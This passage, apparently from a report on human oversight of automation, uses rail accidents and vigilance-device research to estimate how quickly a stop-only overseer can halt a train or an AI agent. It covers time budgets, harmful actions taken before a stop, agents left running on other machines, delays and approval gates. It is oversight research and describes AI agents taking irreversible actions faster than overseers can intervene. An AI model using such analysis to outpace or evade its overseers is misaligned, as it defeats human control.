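The European rail research programme has not filled this gap. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, warn that drivers moving to GoA2 face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill, but they base this on a desk analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden, not on measurements. The programme did run a simulation in the Netherlands with drivers and controllers together, but its main finding was that the controllers' workload rose, because information from the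 automatic trains did not fit the systems and procedures they already used to manage traffic.

### From sleepiness to missed actions

There is good reason to think that fatigue makes people fail to act, which matters for an overseer who can only stop an AI system. Dorrian, Roach and colleagues (2007), in *Simulated train driving*, tested 20 train drivers in a simulator at low, moderate and high levels of fatigue. Braking errors were most common at moderate fatigue. At high fatigue, drivers made fewer wrong responses but more often failed to respond. They also more often drove at least 25% over the speed limit, and the train's safety equipment had to apply the brakes more often. Dorrian and colleagues describe this as disengagement from the train.

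For someone driving by hand, doing less has mixed effects, because it also means doing fewer wrong things. A stop-only overseer gets almost none of that benefit, because missing a stop is a failure to act. The drivers were also only moderately good at judging how much fatigue had affected their performance, so it is risky to rely on overseers to report that they are too tired to continue.

Train drivers also get dangerously sleepy on the job. Torsvall and Åkerstedt recorded the brain activity of train drivers at work in 1987 and found more signs of sleepiness on night runs than on day runs. Marinakos mentions several reports of American train drivers falling asleep on duty. But these drivers were running their trains themselves, often at night or after too little rest, so the field evidence cannot show whether supervising an automatic train would be worse, or by how much.

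### How much weight the experiments can bear

Several small studies mostly agree that supervisors react later than drivers. Marinakos and colleagues, Spring and colleagues, and Brandenburger and Jipp all found a delay, using different simulators and events and both students and professionals. Lanzilotta and Sheridan did not find one, but their data do not rule it out. A delay therefore seems likely, though its size is very uncertain. The evidence that supervising is more tiring than driving is much weaker, because the direct comparison by Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann found no difference.

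Problems were far more common in the simulators than on a real railway. They occurred about every 30 minutes in Lanzilotta and Sheridan's experiment and about every 15 minutes in Marinakos's, where the instructor also told participants roughly how many equipment faults to expect. If people are more reluctant to report faults when faults are rare, as laboratory work suggests, the experiments probably underestimate how often a working overseer would miss one.

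Other features of the experiments could push the results either way. A driver with ten years in the cab may spot an oddity sooner than a student who has had a few hours to learn what normal running looks like, but may also have learned from years of uneventful journeys that oddities are nearly always harmless. The stakes were also low. In Marinakos's experiment, participants lost one dollar of bonus for the worst collision and 30 cents for an unnecessary emergency stop. On most railways, a collision is far worse relative to an unnecessary stop.

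A more serious gap is that the automation itself hardly ever failed. Participants watched for failed motors, hot bearings, stuck cars and a broken signal while the autopilot kept driving correctly, so the experiments hardly tested complacency. Marinakos and colleagues raise this problem and point to three studies of adaptive cruise control in cars. When the cruise control failed, drivers using it hit other vehicles more often than drivers who had been in manual control. This may have been partly because they trusted the system to handle the situation.

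None of these experiments compared people who could only stop an automatic train with people who had full control of the same train, so the effect of having only the power to stop remains unmeasured. To detect a fall in the share of faults caught from 80% to 70% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 290 faults in each group. Marinakos's experiment had 27 for each mode. At the earlier example's rate of one fault every 28 hours, 290 faults would take more than 8,000 hours of watching per group.

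## Devices and routines meant to keep the overseer alert

Equipment that checks whether a driver is alert has to rely on an outward sign, such as pressure on a pedal, a repeated press, use of the controls or, more recently, open eyes. These signs are only proxies for whether the driver would notice a fault and act on it. Even a perfect device would help only with attention, the first of the five steps in a successful stop.

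### A foot on the pedal

A dead man's control is a handle or pedal that the driver must keep in position. Releasing it cuts the power and applies the brakes. It detects only pressure, so it works when a driver falls off the seat or leaves the cab, but not when a driver falls asleep or collapses with weight still on the pedal.

A collapse of this kind probably caused the accident near Waterfall, south of Sydney, on 31 January 2003. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, the driver very probably became incapacitated soon after leaving Waterfall station, with the power at maximum. The train overturned about 70 seconds after he had applied full power, at 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died.

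The pedal's design made some allowance for a slumped driver. It had to stay in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure triggered the brakes. But when investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others, setting one took between 84 and 96 newtons of force, and the pedals released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The driver weighed about 118 kg. In simulator tests, police volunteers of the same build pretended to be unconscious, and the weight of their legs kept the pedal in position.

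The railway had known for years that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal down. An instructor reported in November 1988 that his legs did this, and in 1991 the manufacturer accepted that it could happen with a driver heavier than 115 kg. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the system safer since. Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately, by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators examined 29 other cars at random and found matching wear marks in every one.

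The railway's second safeguard against a collapsed driver was the guard, who rode at the back. He was close to being a stop-only overseer, because he could call the driver or apply the emergency brake but could not drive the train. He neither called nor braked, and the NSW Ministry of Transport gives several likely reasons. He was probably very tired, he was used to trains running fast on that stretch, and he knew the driver as a cautious man. He had no alarm for excessive speed and had not been trained to recognise an out-of-control train. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. A device that kept him awake would have solved only part of the problem, because he also needed to know how fast the train should have been going.

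### Repeated responses

A timed vigilance device requires the driver to do something at intervals, which a slumped body cannot do. In the common form of the German Sifa, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a light comes on, then an alarm sounds, and a few seconds later the train brakes. The weakness is the delay between the driver's last response and the start of braking. If the two warnings last five seconds in total, a train at 100 km/h covers almost a kilometre in that time.

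A study for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that a vigilance device of a type already fitted to some other trains in the region would have prevented the accident. There was little time to spare, since only devices that adjust to speed and to the driver's use of the controls could finish their warnings in under 60 seconds. The investigators cautioned that such a device can't fully replace a dead man's control, because on another stretch of track a train might overturn before the warnings had finished.

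Canada had faced a similar choice of equipment much earlier. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) examined how a freight train ran head-on into a passenger train in Alberta on 8 February 1986, killing 23 people. The signals had worked properly, but Foisy concluded that the freight crew had ignored signals to stop, lacked alertness and were probably chronically fatigued, according to Unifor Local 4000's *30 years since the Hinton train disaster*.

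According to *Hinton train collision*, an account on UrbanToronto's discussion forum, the freight locomotive had a dead man's pedal, but many train drivers found these pedals tiresome and held them down with a heavy weight, often a worn brake shoe. Nobody could establish whether this crew had done so, because the collision destroyed the leading locomotive. A more advanced control that required repeated responses was available, but that locomotive did not have it. Hinton is therefore weak evidence about how pedals fail, but the drivers' use of weights, like the flag sticks at Waterfall, is better evidence that people will disable a device that makes their work uncomfortable.

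On 1 December 2013, a Metro-North commuter train derailed at Spuyten Duyvil, New York, killing four people. It was travelling at 82 mph (132 km/h) on a curve with a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the engineer had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed severe sleep apnea, which a recent change in his working hours had made worse. The cab had a dead man's pedal, which worked as expected when investigators tested it, according to SMART Union's *NTSB team departs Metro-North crash site*. Presumably the sleeping engineer's foot had kept it down.

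The cab had no alerter, the usual American name for a vigilance device, and the rules did not require one. An alerter sounds a warning when the engineer has taken no action for a set time, and can then apply the brakes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailment of Metro-North Passenger Train 8808* puts the last use of the controls at 7:14:37 and the train's entry into the 30 mph zone at 7:16:45. An alerter that braked one minute after that last use would have acted 68 seconds before the train reached the zone. The Federal Railroad Administration says only that an alerter would have been a safeguard against losing awareness. Metro-North later began fitting alerters to the cab cars that lacked them.

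The agency also ran the engineer's hours of work and rest through a fatigue model, which rated fatigue as unlikely. Such a model cannot detect a sleep disorder that nobody has diagnosed, so an employer who gives overseers enough time off still can't assume they are rested.

### What a response proves

A driver who is fast asleep will usually fail to respond to a vigilance device, but a drowsy one may still respond. In *Towards cooperative management of fatigue and vigilance in railway operations*, Berdal, Gadmer and Richard cite studies of the German Sifa and its French counterpart, the VACMA, in which drivers could perform basic actions at very low levels of vigilance. The East German railway found evidence of this in accidents where drivers had fallen asleep while the pedal kept being worked. It introduced a version with a light that came on at random times and distances, which the driver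 had to acknowledge by pressing a button. Random timing makes it harder to respond by rhythm alone, but a driver can still see the light and press the button without looking at the track.

Some devices accept ordinary use of the controls as a response, which saves a busy driver from pressing a button as well. Berdal and colleagues describe one that the manufacturer Alstom developed for trams. It ignores repetitions of the same command, so a driver can't reset it by fidgeting unconsciously. When the driver lets the tram coast, there are no commands to detect, so the system falls back on the standard vigilance device.

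Automation makes this a much bigger problem. A GoA2 driver may travel between stations without needing to touch the power or brakes, and a stop-only overseer has a single control that they should hardly ever use. A device that relies on use of the controls therefore has almost nothing to detect, however attentive the overseer is. That leaves the button press, the response people can most easily make without thinking.

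### Cancelling a warning by habit

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) alerts train drivers to the signal ahead. When a train approaches a green signal, a bell or similar tone sounds in the cab. Before a caution or stop signal, a horn sounds instead, and the driver has a few seconds to press a button. Pressing it silences the horn, prevents automatic braking and leaves a yellow and black disc on display as a reminder. The driver is then responsible for slowing the train.

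*Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021), a report for Canada's transport ministry, lists "automatic responding" among the weaknesses of such systems. A train driver on a busy line may cancel the horn many times in a shift, and can start pressing the button without taking in what the warning is about.

In London in 1999, a train driver cancelled the warning horn at a red signal and carried on into the path of another train. The collision, at Ladbroke Grove, killed 31 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen thought that poor visibility of the signal and low sunlight had probably led him to believe he could proceed, so habit may not have been the cause. If he thought the signal was yellow, the horn could not have corrected him, because it sounds the same for yellow as for red.

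Cancelling the horn by habit is a real risk, but its frequency is uncertain because accidents are poor evidence of how often drivers do it. The recorder shows when the driver pressed the button but not what the driver was thinking, and investigators rarely look at the far more common journeys where a driver cancelled the horn and then braked correctly. In a 2005 analysis, McLeod, Walker and Moray argued that drivers' performance with AWS can only be understood from the driver's state of mind in a particular situation.

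Computer users also seem to respond to prompts by habit. In a field experiment with about 80,000 people, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that users were more likely to accept a consent request when it looked like a software licence agreement, evidently because it looked familiar. Approving an AI agent's actions could become a similar habit. In each case, the same quick movement lets the process continue, whatever the warning or prompt is about.

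The comparison with AWS has an important limit, because cancelling the horn only acknowledges the warning, while clicking at an approval gate decides whether the action goes ahead. A driver is right to cancel every horn, even at a red signal, provided that the driver then brakes. A careful user should sometimes refuse, so one who approves every prompt may not be doing the job properly. AWS can show how a response becomes automatic, but not how often people approve something they should have refused.

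Ahmadi Rad and colleagues conclude that automatic braking should depend on whether a situation is unsafe, not on whether the driver failed to acknowledge a warning. Equipment that enforces signals and speed limits works this way.

### Watching the driver's eyes

Cameras may monitor attention more directly than buttons can. Trams in Croydon, south London, were fitted with them after an accident at Sandilands on 9 November 2016, when a tram entered a curve at about 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h, and overturned. Seven passengers died. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness on a stretch where he had little to do, possibly because of a microsleep, a brief involuntary lapse into sleep. A jury later acquitted him. The tram had a dead man's control, but nothing that could detect a loss of awareness in a driver who was still holding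 it.

The operator then fitted a device called Guardian, which tracks the driver's eyes and head, and sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat when it detects signs of sleep or distraction. The network also got equipment that brakes trams going too fast at certain places, so it would be hard to credit any later improvement in safety to Guardian alone.

American tests suggest that such monitoring is harder in a train cab than in a car. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) had nine passenger train engineers make a dull night-time run in a full-size simulator, about two hours each way. A single fixed camera recorded all nine, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

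The camera tended to fail when it was most needed, because it lost sight of people who stood up or moved around, which drivers are more likely to do when they are tired and trying to stay awake. The longest gap lasted more than four minutes, and the system could not have distinguished a tracking failure from a driver who had collapsed out of view. Its tracking of the pupils, which helps to show where someone is looking, was poor for more than half of every participant's session.

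These gaps make the results hard to trust. The camera system recorded 64 periods of more than ten seconds in which an engineer was apparently not looking at the track. The five people wearing glasses accounted for 58 of these, so interference between the two systems may explain many of them. One participant had 21 such periods in about four hours, enough to stop the train about every 11 minutes if each had triggered the brakes.

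The two systems also differed in the eye closures they recorded. For the five people who used both, the glasses recorded 14 closures of more than ten seconds and the camera recorded three, even though data were missing from three of the glasses' ten half-sessions. Video showed that one supposed closure of more than three minutes was an error, probably because the glasses had moved.

Dunn and colleagues conclude that neither system is ready for use in a real cab. Using several cameras might solve the problem of movement, but would cost more. The study assessed the quality of the data and did not test whether a warning would help an engineer notice an obstruction sooner. Even perfect eye tracking would miss an engineer who was looking at the track but thinking about something else.

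Other sensors measure the body. Wristbands can track sleep and heart rate, headbands record brain activity, and radar can pick up breathing and heartbeat through clothing. Their readings are hard to interpret. Berdal and colleagues point out that signs of stress in the heart and skin may come from the driver's private life as well as from the journey. People also have to tolerate being monitored. The engineers found the glasses uncomfortable and preferred the unobtrusive camera, but Dunn and colleagues note that cameras can raise fears of punishment by managers. Given what drivers did to their pedals, people's willingness to be monitored may matter as much as the sensors' accuracy.

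### Shorter watches and rotation

The evidence for breaks, which includes Mackworth's experiments, is stronger than the evidence for most of these devices. Because most of the decline in alertness comes in the first half-hour or so, the evidence favours watches of that length or less over a single break in the middle of a long shift. Airports in Europe commonly move baggage screeners away from the X-ray screen after about 20 minutes.

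The main drawback of having two people alternate every half-hour is that each post needs twice as many staff, and on a train both have to be on board. Oversight may also be weaker just after each change, while the new overseer works out what the system is doing. And a break can only restore people's performance to its starting level, at which they already miss some faults.

Rotating people between day and night shifts, however, can cause sleepiness. The NTSB partly blamed a change in working hours for the engineer falling asleep at Spuyten Duyvil. The driver at Waterfall had just returned to early shifts after a five-week holiday. The investigators thought he had almost certainly felt some acute fatigue on his two mornings back at work, but considered a medical collapse the more likely cause of the accident.

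### Giving the overseer more to do

An extra task might help if boredom is the problem. In *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015) tested this with ten drivers, who each completed two undemanding simulator runs. During one run, an experimenter asked them questions about their work at fixed intervals. The drivers reported that during that run they put in more effort, felt more alert and took longer to become sleepy, but the researchers found no difference in how well they kept to speed limits or responded to events such as people on the track and a failed level crossing.

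This could mean that the questions improved only how the drivers felt. The sample of ten people was also small, and the training simulator timed their reactions less precisely than the researchers had wanted. The researchers suggest that motivated drivers may have tried harder in the ordinary run to make up for its dullness. In any case, it would be a mistake to judge a countermeasure by asking overseers whether they feel alert.

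Experiments with car drivers are more encouraging, though the benefits are narrow. Robinson and colleagues review several:

- Trivia questions reduced fatigue and improved driving, but only while the questions continued.
- Drivers who could play a spoken game whenever they liked made fewer mistakes, although their performance still declined over time.
- Drivers who listened to a story and retold it held a steadier position on the road, but followed the car in front more closely.
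- A phone call made drivers feel more awake, and the effect shrank as they got used to the calls.

Much of the improvement was in steering or other continuous control of the car, which a stop-only overseer does not do. Steering more steadily does not guarantee that a person will notice a rare fault. The side effects are more likely to apply to a stop-only overseer. A radio or a conversation could mask an audible alarm, and a quiz could distract the overseer from the system at the wrong moment. Berdal and colleagues add that constantly engaging drivers may improve their performance for a while but will probably make them more tired later, because it denies them rest.

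A better task might direct overseers' attention to what they are watching. Spring and colleagues designed a vigilance device that would give people supervising an automatic train a maths quiz based on upcoming speed signs and signals, answered with nine numbered buttons. They planned to compare it with an ordinary device that needs a single press after a tone, with 60 prompts in a 70-minute journey. They predicted that prompts would improve vigilance, but their paper covers only the experiment's design and reports no results. The idea is sensible because drivers would have to read the signs to answer correctly. However, the quiz would not require them to look for fallen trees, and a driver working out a sum might miss one.

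### Test faults

Airports use another method, called threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This addresses two of the problems with rare faults by making targets more common and giving screeners feedback.

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 they found that rare targets made people less ready to report a target, but no worse at telling targets from other items. Trying to persuade people to report targets more readily failed, but short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare. Such practice is also likely to produce more false stops, because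 it makes people readier to report a target.

Test faults would also let an operator measure how well an overseer is doing. With one real fault in every 10,000 ten-second periods, as in the earlier example, collecting 290 faults takes more than 8,000 hours. If the operator inserted a test fault in one of every 100 periods, collecting that many would take about 81 hours. The operator could then find out which overseers, shifts or displays led to the most missed faults, without waiting for accidents.

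The same ratio means that the overseer would meet about 100 tests for every real fault, and might start to treat each fault as a drill. The tests must therefore be indistinguishable from real faults, and people must respond to both in the same way. The operator also needs to intercept the overseer's response to a test, so that a full train isn't delayed by a stop for a simulated obstacle. This is straightforward with an X-ray image or a camera feed, but much harder when the overseer is looking through a windscreen.

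### Displays that direct attention

Robinson and colleagues describe a car simulator study in which message signs along the route helped drivers stay alert. They think railways could use similar signs, but warn of clutter. A display that highlights a possible obstacle or an unusual reading would help an overseer more directly, since it could make a fault easier to notice as well as regain the overseer's attention.

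Highlighting can lead people to stop searching elsewhere. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) had people look for targets hidden in a landscape while a display marked the location of some of them. The markings helped people detect the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Train drivers who watch an in-cab display and only glance at the track may face the same trade-off. Highlighting therefore works best for faults that designers have foreseen, which are also the faults they could most easily build an automatic stop for.

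## Whether there is time to stop

An attentive overseer who notices a fault and decides to act may still be too late. To prevent the harm, the overseer and the system together have to meet this condition:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{rest}} \le B$$

Here *B* is the time budget, from the first visible sign to the harm, and the last term on the left is the time the system takes to stop after the overseer's command. All of these times vary between occasions, so it isn't enough for the average response to fit within the budget. If the typical response takes exactly as long as the budget, about half of all stops will come too late.

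The condition holds in this simple form when the harm would come at a fixed moment. A braking train postpones the collision as it slows down, so for trains it is easier to compare distances. Suppose that a train is travelling at speed *v*, the driver takes *t* seconds to start braking, and the train then slows at a constant rate *a*. It stops short of an obstacle at distance *d* if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

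### What a driver can see at 160 km/h

A train that slows by 1 m/s every second needs about 990 m to stop from 160 km/h, and each second of delay before braking adds about 44 m. From 80 km/h, it needs about 250 m, and each second of delay adds about 22 m.

Cogan and colleagues measured how soon train drivers notice something on the line. In one of two simulators, 43 professional drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes appeared 800 m ahead and were 90 or 180 cm tall, roughly the height of a child or an adult. They were either bright orange or a duller orange-brown with about half the contrast.

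A 90 cm object 800 m away covers an angle of about 3.9 arcminutes. The cubes covered 3.8 arcminutes in one simulator but 6.7 in the other, so in the second they looked about 1.7 times as large as they would on a real line. The table uses results from the more realistic simulator. The reaction times are geometric means, and the distances are calculated from them, assuming the same braking rate of 1 m/s².

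| Speed | Cube | Reaction time | Distance left when the driver reacted | Distance needed to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 180 cm, bright | 7.0 s | 722 m | 62 m |
| 40 km/h | 90 cm, dull | 11.1 s | 677 m | 62 m |
| 100 km/h | 180 cm, bright | 6.0 s | 634 m | 386 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 cm, dull | 7.8 s | 584 m | 386 m |
| 160 km/h | 180 cm, bright | 2.1 s | 707 m | 988 m |
| 160 km/h | 90 cm, dull | 4.8 s | 588 m | 988 m |

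Drivers reacted sooner at higher speeds, perhaps because an object ahead appears to grow faster. But the train also covers more ground each second, so they had no more distance left to stop in than at low speed, and the braking distance is 16 times as long at 160 km/h as at 40 km/h.

At 100 km/h, the average driver would have stopped about 200 m short of even the small, dull cube. At 160 km/h, the train would have hit the large, bright cube at about 85 km/h and the small, dull one at about 102 km/h. Braking the instant the cube appeared would have reduced the impact speed to about 70 km/h but not prevented the collision. To stop from 160 km/h after a delay of 4.8 seconds, a driver would need to see the object from about 1,200 m away.

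Drivers on a real railway would probably do worse. The participants knew that cubes would appear, and they only had to sound the horn, without judging whether the object was dangerous. The cubes stood on straight, fairly level track with a clear view, and the drives were too short to tire anyone much. The participants were also driving the trains themselves, whereas people who supervise automatic trains seem to brake later. But a lorry stuck on a crossing is much larger than a cube, so a driver might see it from well over 800 m.

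Railways allow for this by relying on signals and detection equipment, rather than the driver's eyes, to establish whether another train is ahead at high speed. When drivers can't rely on signals to show that the track is clear, they have to drive on sight, which in the study meant choosing a speed that suited the visibility and never exceeded 40 km/h. A driver supervising a fast automatic train therefore can't be relied on to stop in time for anything the equipment fails to detect.

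### The collision at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, the train detection equipment failed on Metrorail, Washington's metro. A train running automatically on the Red Line struck a stationary train near Fort Totten station and killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reconstructs what happened.

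Metrorail divided its track into blocks and sent an electrical signal through the rails of each one. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the equipment treated a block as occupied when the signal did not reach the receiver. Near Fort Totten, a transmitter also produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment racks and looked like the real one, so the block registered as empty even with a train standing in it.

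This had been going on for five days. Technicians had replaced a part on 17 June and turned up the transmitter's power, which made the stray signal strong enough to cause the error. After that, almost every train that entered the block disappeared from the system. An undetected train gets no speed commands, so it starts to brake. But these trains had enough momentum to roll into the next block, where the equipment detected them again.

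Train 214 was moving too slowly to do so. Its operator was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust the automation to stop in the right place at stations. He had slowed for the traffic ahead and entered the block at about 25 mph (40 km/h), although the system allowed 45 mph. His train stopped entirely inside the faulty block.

Train 112 was following in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m. it received a command to stop, and it came to rest about 22 seconds later. Its operator announced that there was a train ahead and they would be moving shortly. The system no longer detected train 214, and at 4:57:20 it raised the speed command back to 55 mph (89 km/h). Train 112 accelerated. The collision cut power to the line 48 seconds after the new command, at 4:58:08.

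For most of those 48 seconds, the operator had no sign that anything was wrong. Trains often stopped behind one another during rush hour and then moved off again. A curve and a fence hid train 214 from her. In tests with similar trains, investigators found that part of the stationary train came into view from about 1,180 feet (360 m), and all of it only from 470 feet (143 m). If she had applied the emergency brake when the whole train came into view, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph (39 km/h). If she had applied it three seconds later, she would have hit the train at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

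Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed. They estimated from the damage that the train had been travelling at 49 mph, which suggests that the operator pressed the button later still. The train had no event recorder, so they could not establish when. The NTSB concluded that there was too little time to avoid the collision once train 214 was fully in view.

NTSB's figures imply that a train at 55 mph needed roughly 175 m for an emergency stop, so braking within about seven seconds of the first partial view might have been enough. In that time the operator would have had to recognise part of a train on a curve, with freight tracks on both sides, and realise that it was on her own track and not moving. She would also have had to conclude that the automation, which had just stopped for a train ahead, was now accelerating towards it. Even an alert operator might have stopped in time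 only if she had braked at the first doubt, without waiting to be sure.

Four years earlier, in June 2005, two other operators had stopped in time when the same kind of fault hid stationary trains from the automatic control system in a tunnel near Rosslyn station. Both were supervising automatic trains and stopped after seeing a train ahead, one with about 50 feet (15 m) to spare and the other with about 20 feet (6 m). So this kind of oversight can work when the operator can see far enough ahead, although the margins were small. At 30 mph, braking half a second later would have used up the 20 feet.

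### Automatic trains return to Washington

After the collision, Metrorail's operators drove by hand for more than 15 years. Automatic operation returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, with an operator always in the cab, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line* (2024). The Green and Yellow lines followed in May 2025 and the rest of the system in June, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025).

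Leon (2025) writes in *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time* that operators now work the doors, make announcements and watch the track, and take over in bad weather or when there is work on the line. Automation also let trains return to their original top speed of 75 mph (121 km/h), compared with a limit of 59 mph on the Red Line in 2009. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a train needs about 60% more track to stop from 75 mph than from 59 mph, but the operator can see no further than before.

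The most visible problem since then has been trains running past the end of the platform. Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 such overruns between January and late October 2025, when trains mostly ran automatically, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when operators mostly drove by hand. In April 2025, the commission had advised against extending automatic operation beyond the Red Line, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. When it agreed in June to automatic operation on the last three lines, one of its six conditions was that Metrorail keep analysing and reducing overruns.

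An overrun is usually far less serious than a collision, but the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026) warns that the train could hit track workers or leave passengers unable to get out in an emergency. Overruns are also an everyday example of an operator having too little time to step in. The operator can see the platform coming but has to judge whether the train is braking late. By the time this is obvious, the train may no longer be able to stop at its marker. The figures don't show how many overruns operators prevented, and the causes vary. Metrorail checks each overrun for faults in the train, the trackside equipment and the operator's actions.

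In October 2026, officials advanced a plan that could eventually put one line of Washington's transit system fully under computer control and remove the operator's role there, according to the Associated Press' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

### Ten more actions

For an AI agent, one can do the same calculation with actions in place of metres. If an agent acts every τ seconds and the overseer needs *t* seconds to stop it, the number of further actions after the first bad one is

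$$n = \frac{t}{\tau}$$

An agent that acts every 2 seconds takes ten more actions while an overseer spends 20 seconds stopping it. Twenty seconds is not especially slow, because the overseer has to read an unfamiliar command, recall what the agent was supposed to be doing, decide that the command is wrong and press a key.

Five such agents working in parallel take fifty actions in the same 20 seconds. If all five are following the same mistaken instruction, all fifty may be harmful. If only one has gone wrong, ten may be harmful, and an overseer who halts everything also interrupts four agents that were working properly. This assumes that the overseer is as quick with five agents as with one. An overseer who checks them in turn will probably be slower, so the number of actions taken before the stop could grow faster than the number of agents.

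Unlike a train, software has no braking distance, and a program can halt between one action and the next. But as Perez points out, stopping an agentic system at one point may leave it running elsewhere, for instance when several agents run on different machines. In that case, the system comes to rest only when the last agent has stopped.

Whether anyone can undo the actions matters more than how many there are. Ten mistaken edits to a document with a saved history may take a few minutes to undo, while a single mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Suppose that after the fault each action has a 5% chance of doing irreversible harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one causes such harm is about 40% over ten actions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 92% over fifty.

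The 20 seconds also start only when the overseer could see that something is wrong. If an agent misunderstands its task and works normally for an hour on the wrong files, the first visible sign may be the deletion itself. In that case the overseer has no time to prevent the deletion, however quickly they react.

### Making the time budget longer

Designers can enlarge the time budget by delaying dangerous actions, by limiting the system's speed, or by giving earlier warning.

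A delay works best if it applies only to actions that nobody can undo. For example, the agent announces that it is about to send a payment, then waits 30 seconds so the overseer can stop it. If one action in 20 is irreversible and the agent does nothing else while it waits, 20 actions take 70 seconds instead of 40. That slowdown is considerable, but probably acceptable for many tasks. If the designers can't tell which actions are dangerous and delay every one by 30 seconds, the agent becomes 16 times slower.

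The overseer's time is another limit. With this delay, a single agent presents one irreversible action every 70 seconds, and five agents together present one about every 14 seconds. An overseer who needs 20 seconds to judge each action will fall further behind, and the actions they haven't reached will go ahead when their delays run out. The same person could just about keep up with three agents. More agents would need longer delays, more overseers or fewer dangerous actions.

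Speed limits have a similar trade-off. With a view of 800 m and a delay of five seconds, a train could travel at up to about 127 km/h and still stop in time. But the railway would have to run every train at 40 km/h to make the small, dull cube as harmless as it was at that speed, and a 100 km journey would then take two and a half hours, compared with about 38 minutes at 160 km/h. Railways therefore keep the lowest limits for situations where the ordinary protection is missing. On Metrorail in 2009, for instance, a train without speed commands could run only under manual control, with permission from the control centre, at no more than 14 mph (23 km/h).

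If an agent is to take only one more action during the overseer's 20 seconds, it can act only once every 20 seconds. A job of 1,000 actions would then take more than five and a half hours instead of 33 minutes. At that pace, a person might as well do many jobs by hand. A narrower limit, such as a maximum number of messages or payments per minute, restricts the damage without slowing the agent's reading, searching and drafting.

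Earlier warnings can give the overseer more time without slowing the system. An agent that lists its next ten steps before taking them gives the overseer another 20 seconds, as long as the list is accurate and the agent sticks to it. Warnings can also come from the equipment. The operator at Fort Totten had only seconds to act, but the faulty block had been failing for five days, and anyone who recognised the failure could have stopped the trains long before she was in danger.

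Metrorail's control centre received far too many alarms about such failures, about 8,000 a week, or one every 76 seconds. The software classed them as minor and cleared them without anyone having to respond, and NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to foresee the collision. After the near-collisions at Rosslyn, engineers devised a better test for the track equipment, which would have revealed the fault near Fort Totten, but none of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew about the test. NTSB recommended automatic alerts in real time, and Metrorail replied that it would first have to reduce the number of false alarms.

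All three methods are least burdensome when designers know in advance which actions or conditions are dangerous. Designers who know this can also use an approval gate, which holds a payment until a person approves it instead of sending it after 30 seconds. The extra waiting is probably worth it for the few actions that could do the most damage.

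## Deciding to stop when stopping has costs

An overseer who sees a danger in time may still let the system run. A stop delays passengers or loses work, it can embarrass the person who ordered it, and the danger might have passed without harm. The decision therefore depends on how likely the harm is and how serious the drawbacks of stopping are.

### The stopping threshold

Let *p* be the probability that harm follows if the system keeps running, *H* the size of the harm, *S* the cost of a stop, and *q* the probability that a stop prevents the harm. If the overseer does nothing, the expected loss is *pH*. If the overseer stops the system, the expected loss is *S* plus whatever harm the stop fails to prevent, *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Stopping is better when

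$$S + p(1-q)H < pH \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{S}{qH}$$

If the harm is 500 times as bad as a stop, and a stop prevents it half the time, an ideal overseer would stop the system whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(0.5 × 500), or 0.4%.

At a threshold of 0.4%, 249 out of 250 borderline stops are unnecessary, so an overseer can decide correctly and still seem wrong almost every time. The overseer in the earlier example, who made 111 false stops for each correct one, was still right to stop on average, because the chance of a fault at each stop was about 0.9%, which is above the threshold. But the formula assumes that every stop does the same harm. When stops are as frequent as that overseer's, each one probably does more harm, because delays accumulate and passengers stop taking the train.

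Now suppose that the employer punishes the overseer whenever a stop proves unnecessary, and that the punishment feels as bad to the overseer as a cost of *F*. This happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the overseer's own threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{S+F}{qH+F}$$

| Situation | Chance of harm needed to justify a stop |
|---|---|
| A stop always prevents the harm | 0.2% |
| A stop prevents the harm half the time | 0.4% |
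| A stop comes late and prevents the harm one time in ten | 2% |
| Half the time, with a penalty 10 times the cost of a stop | 4.2% |
| Half the time, with a penalty 50 times the cost of a stop | 17% |

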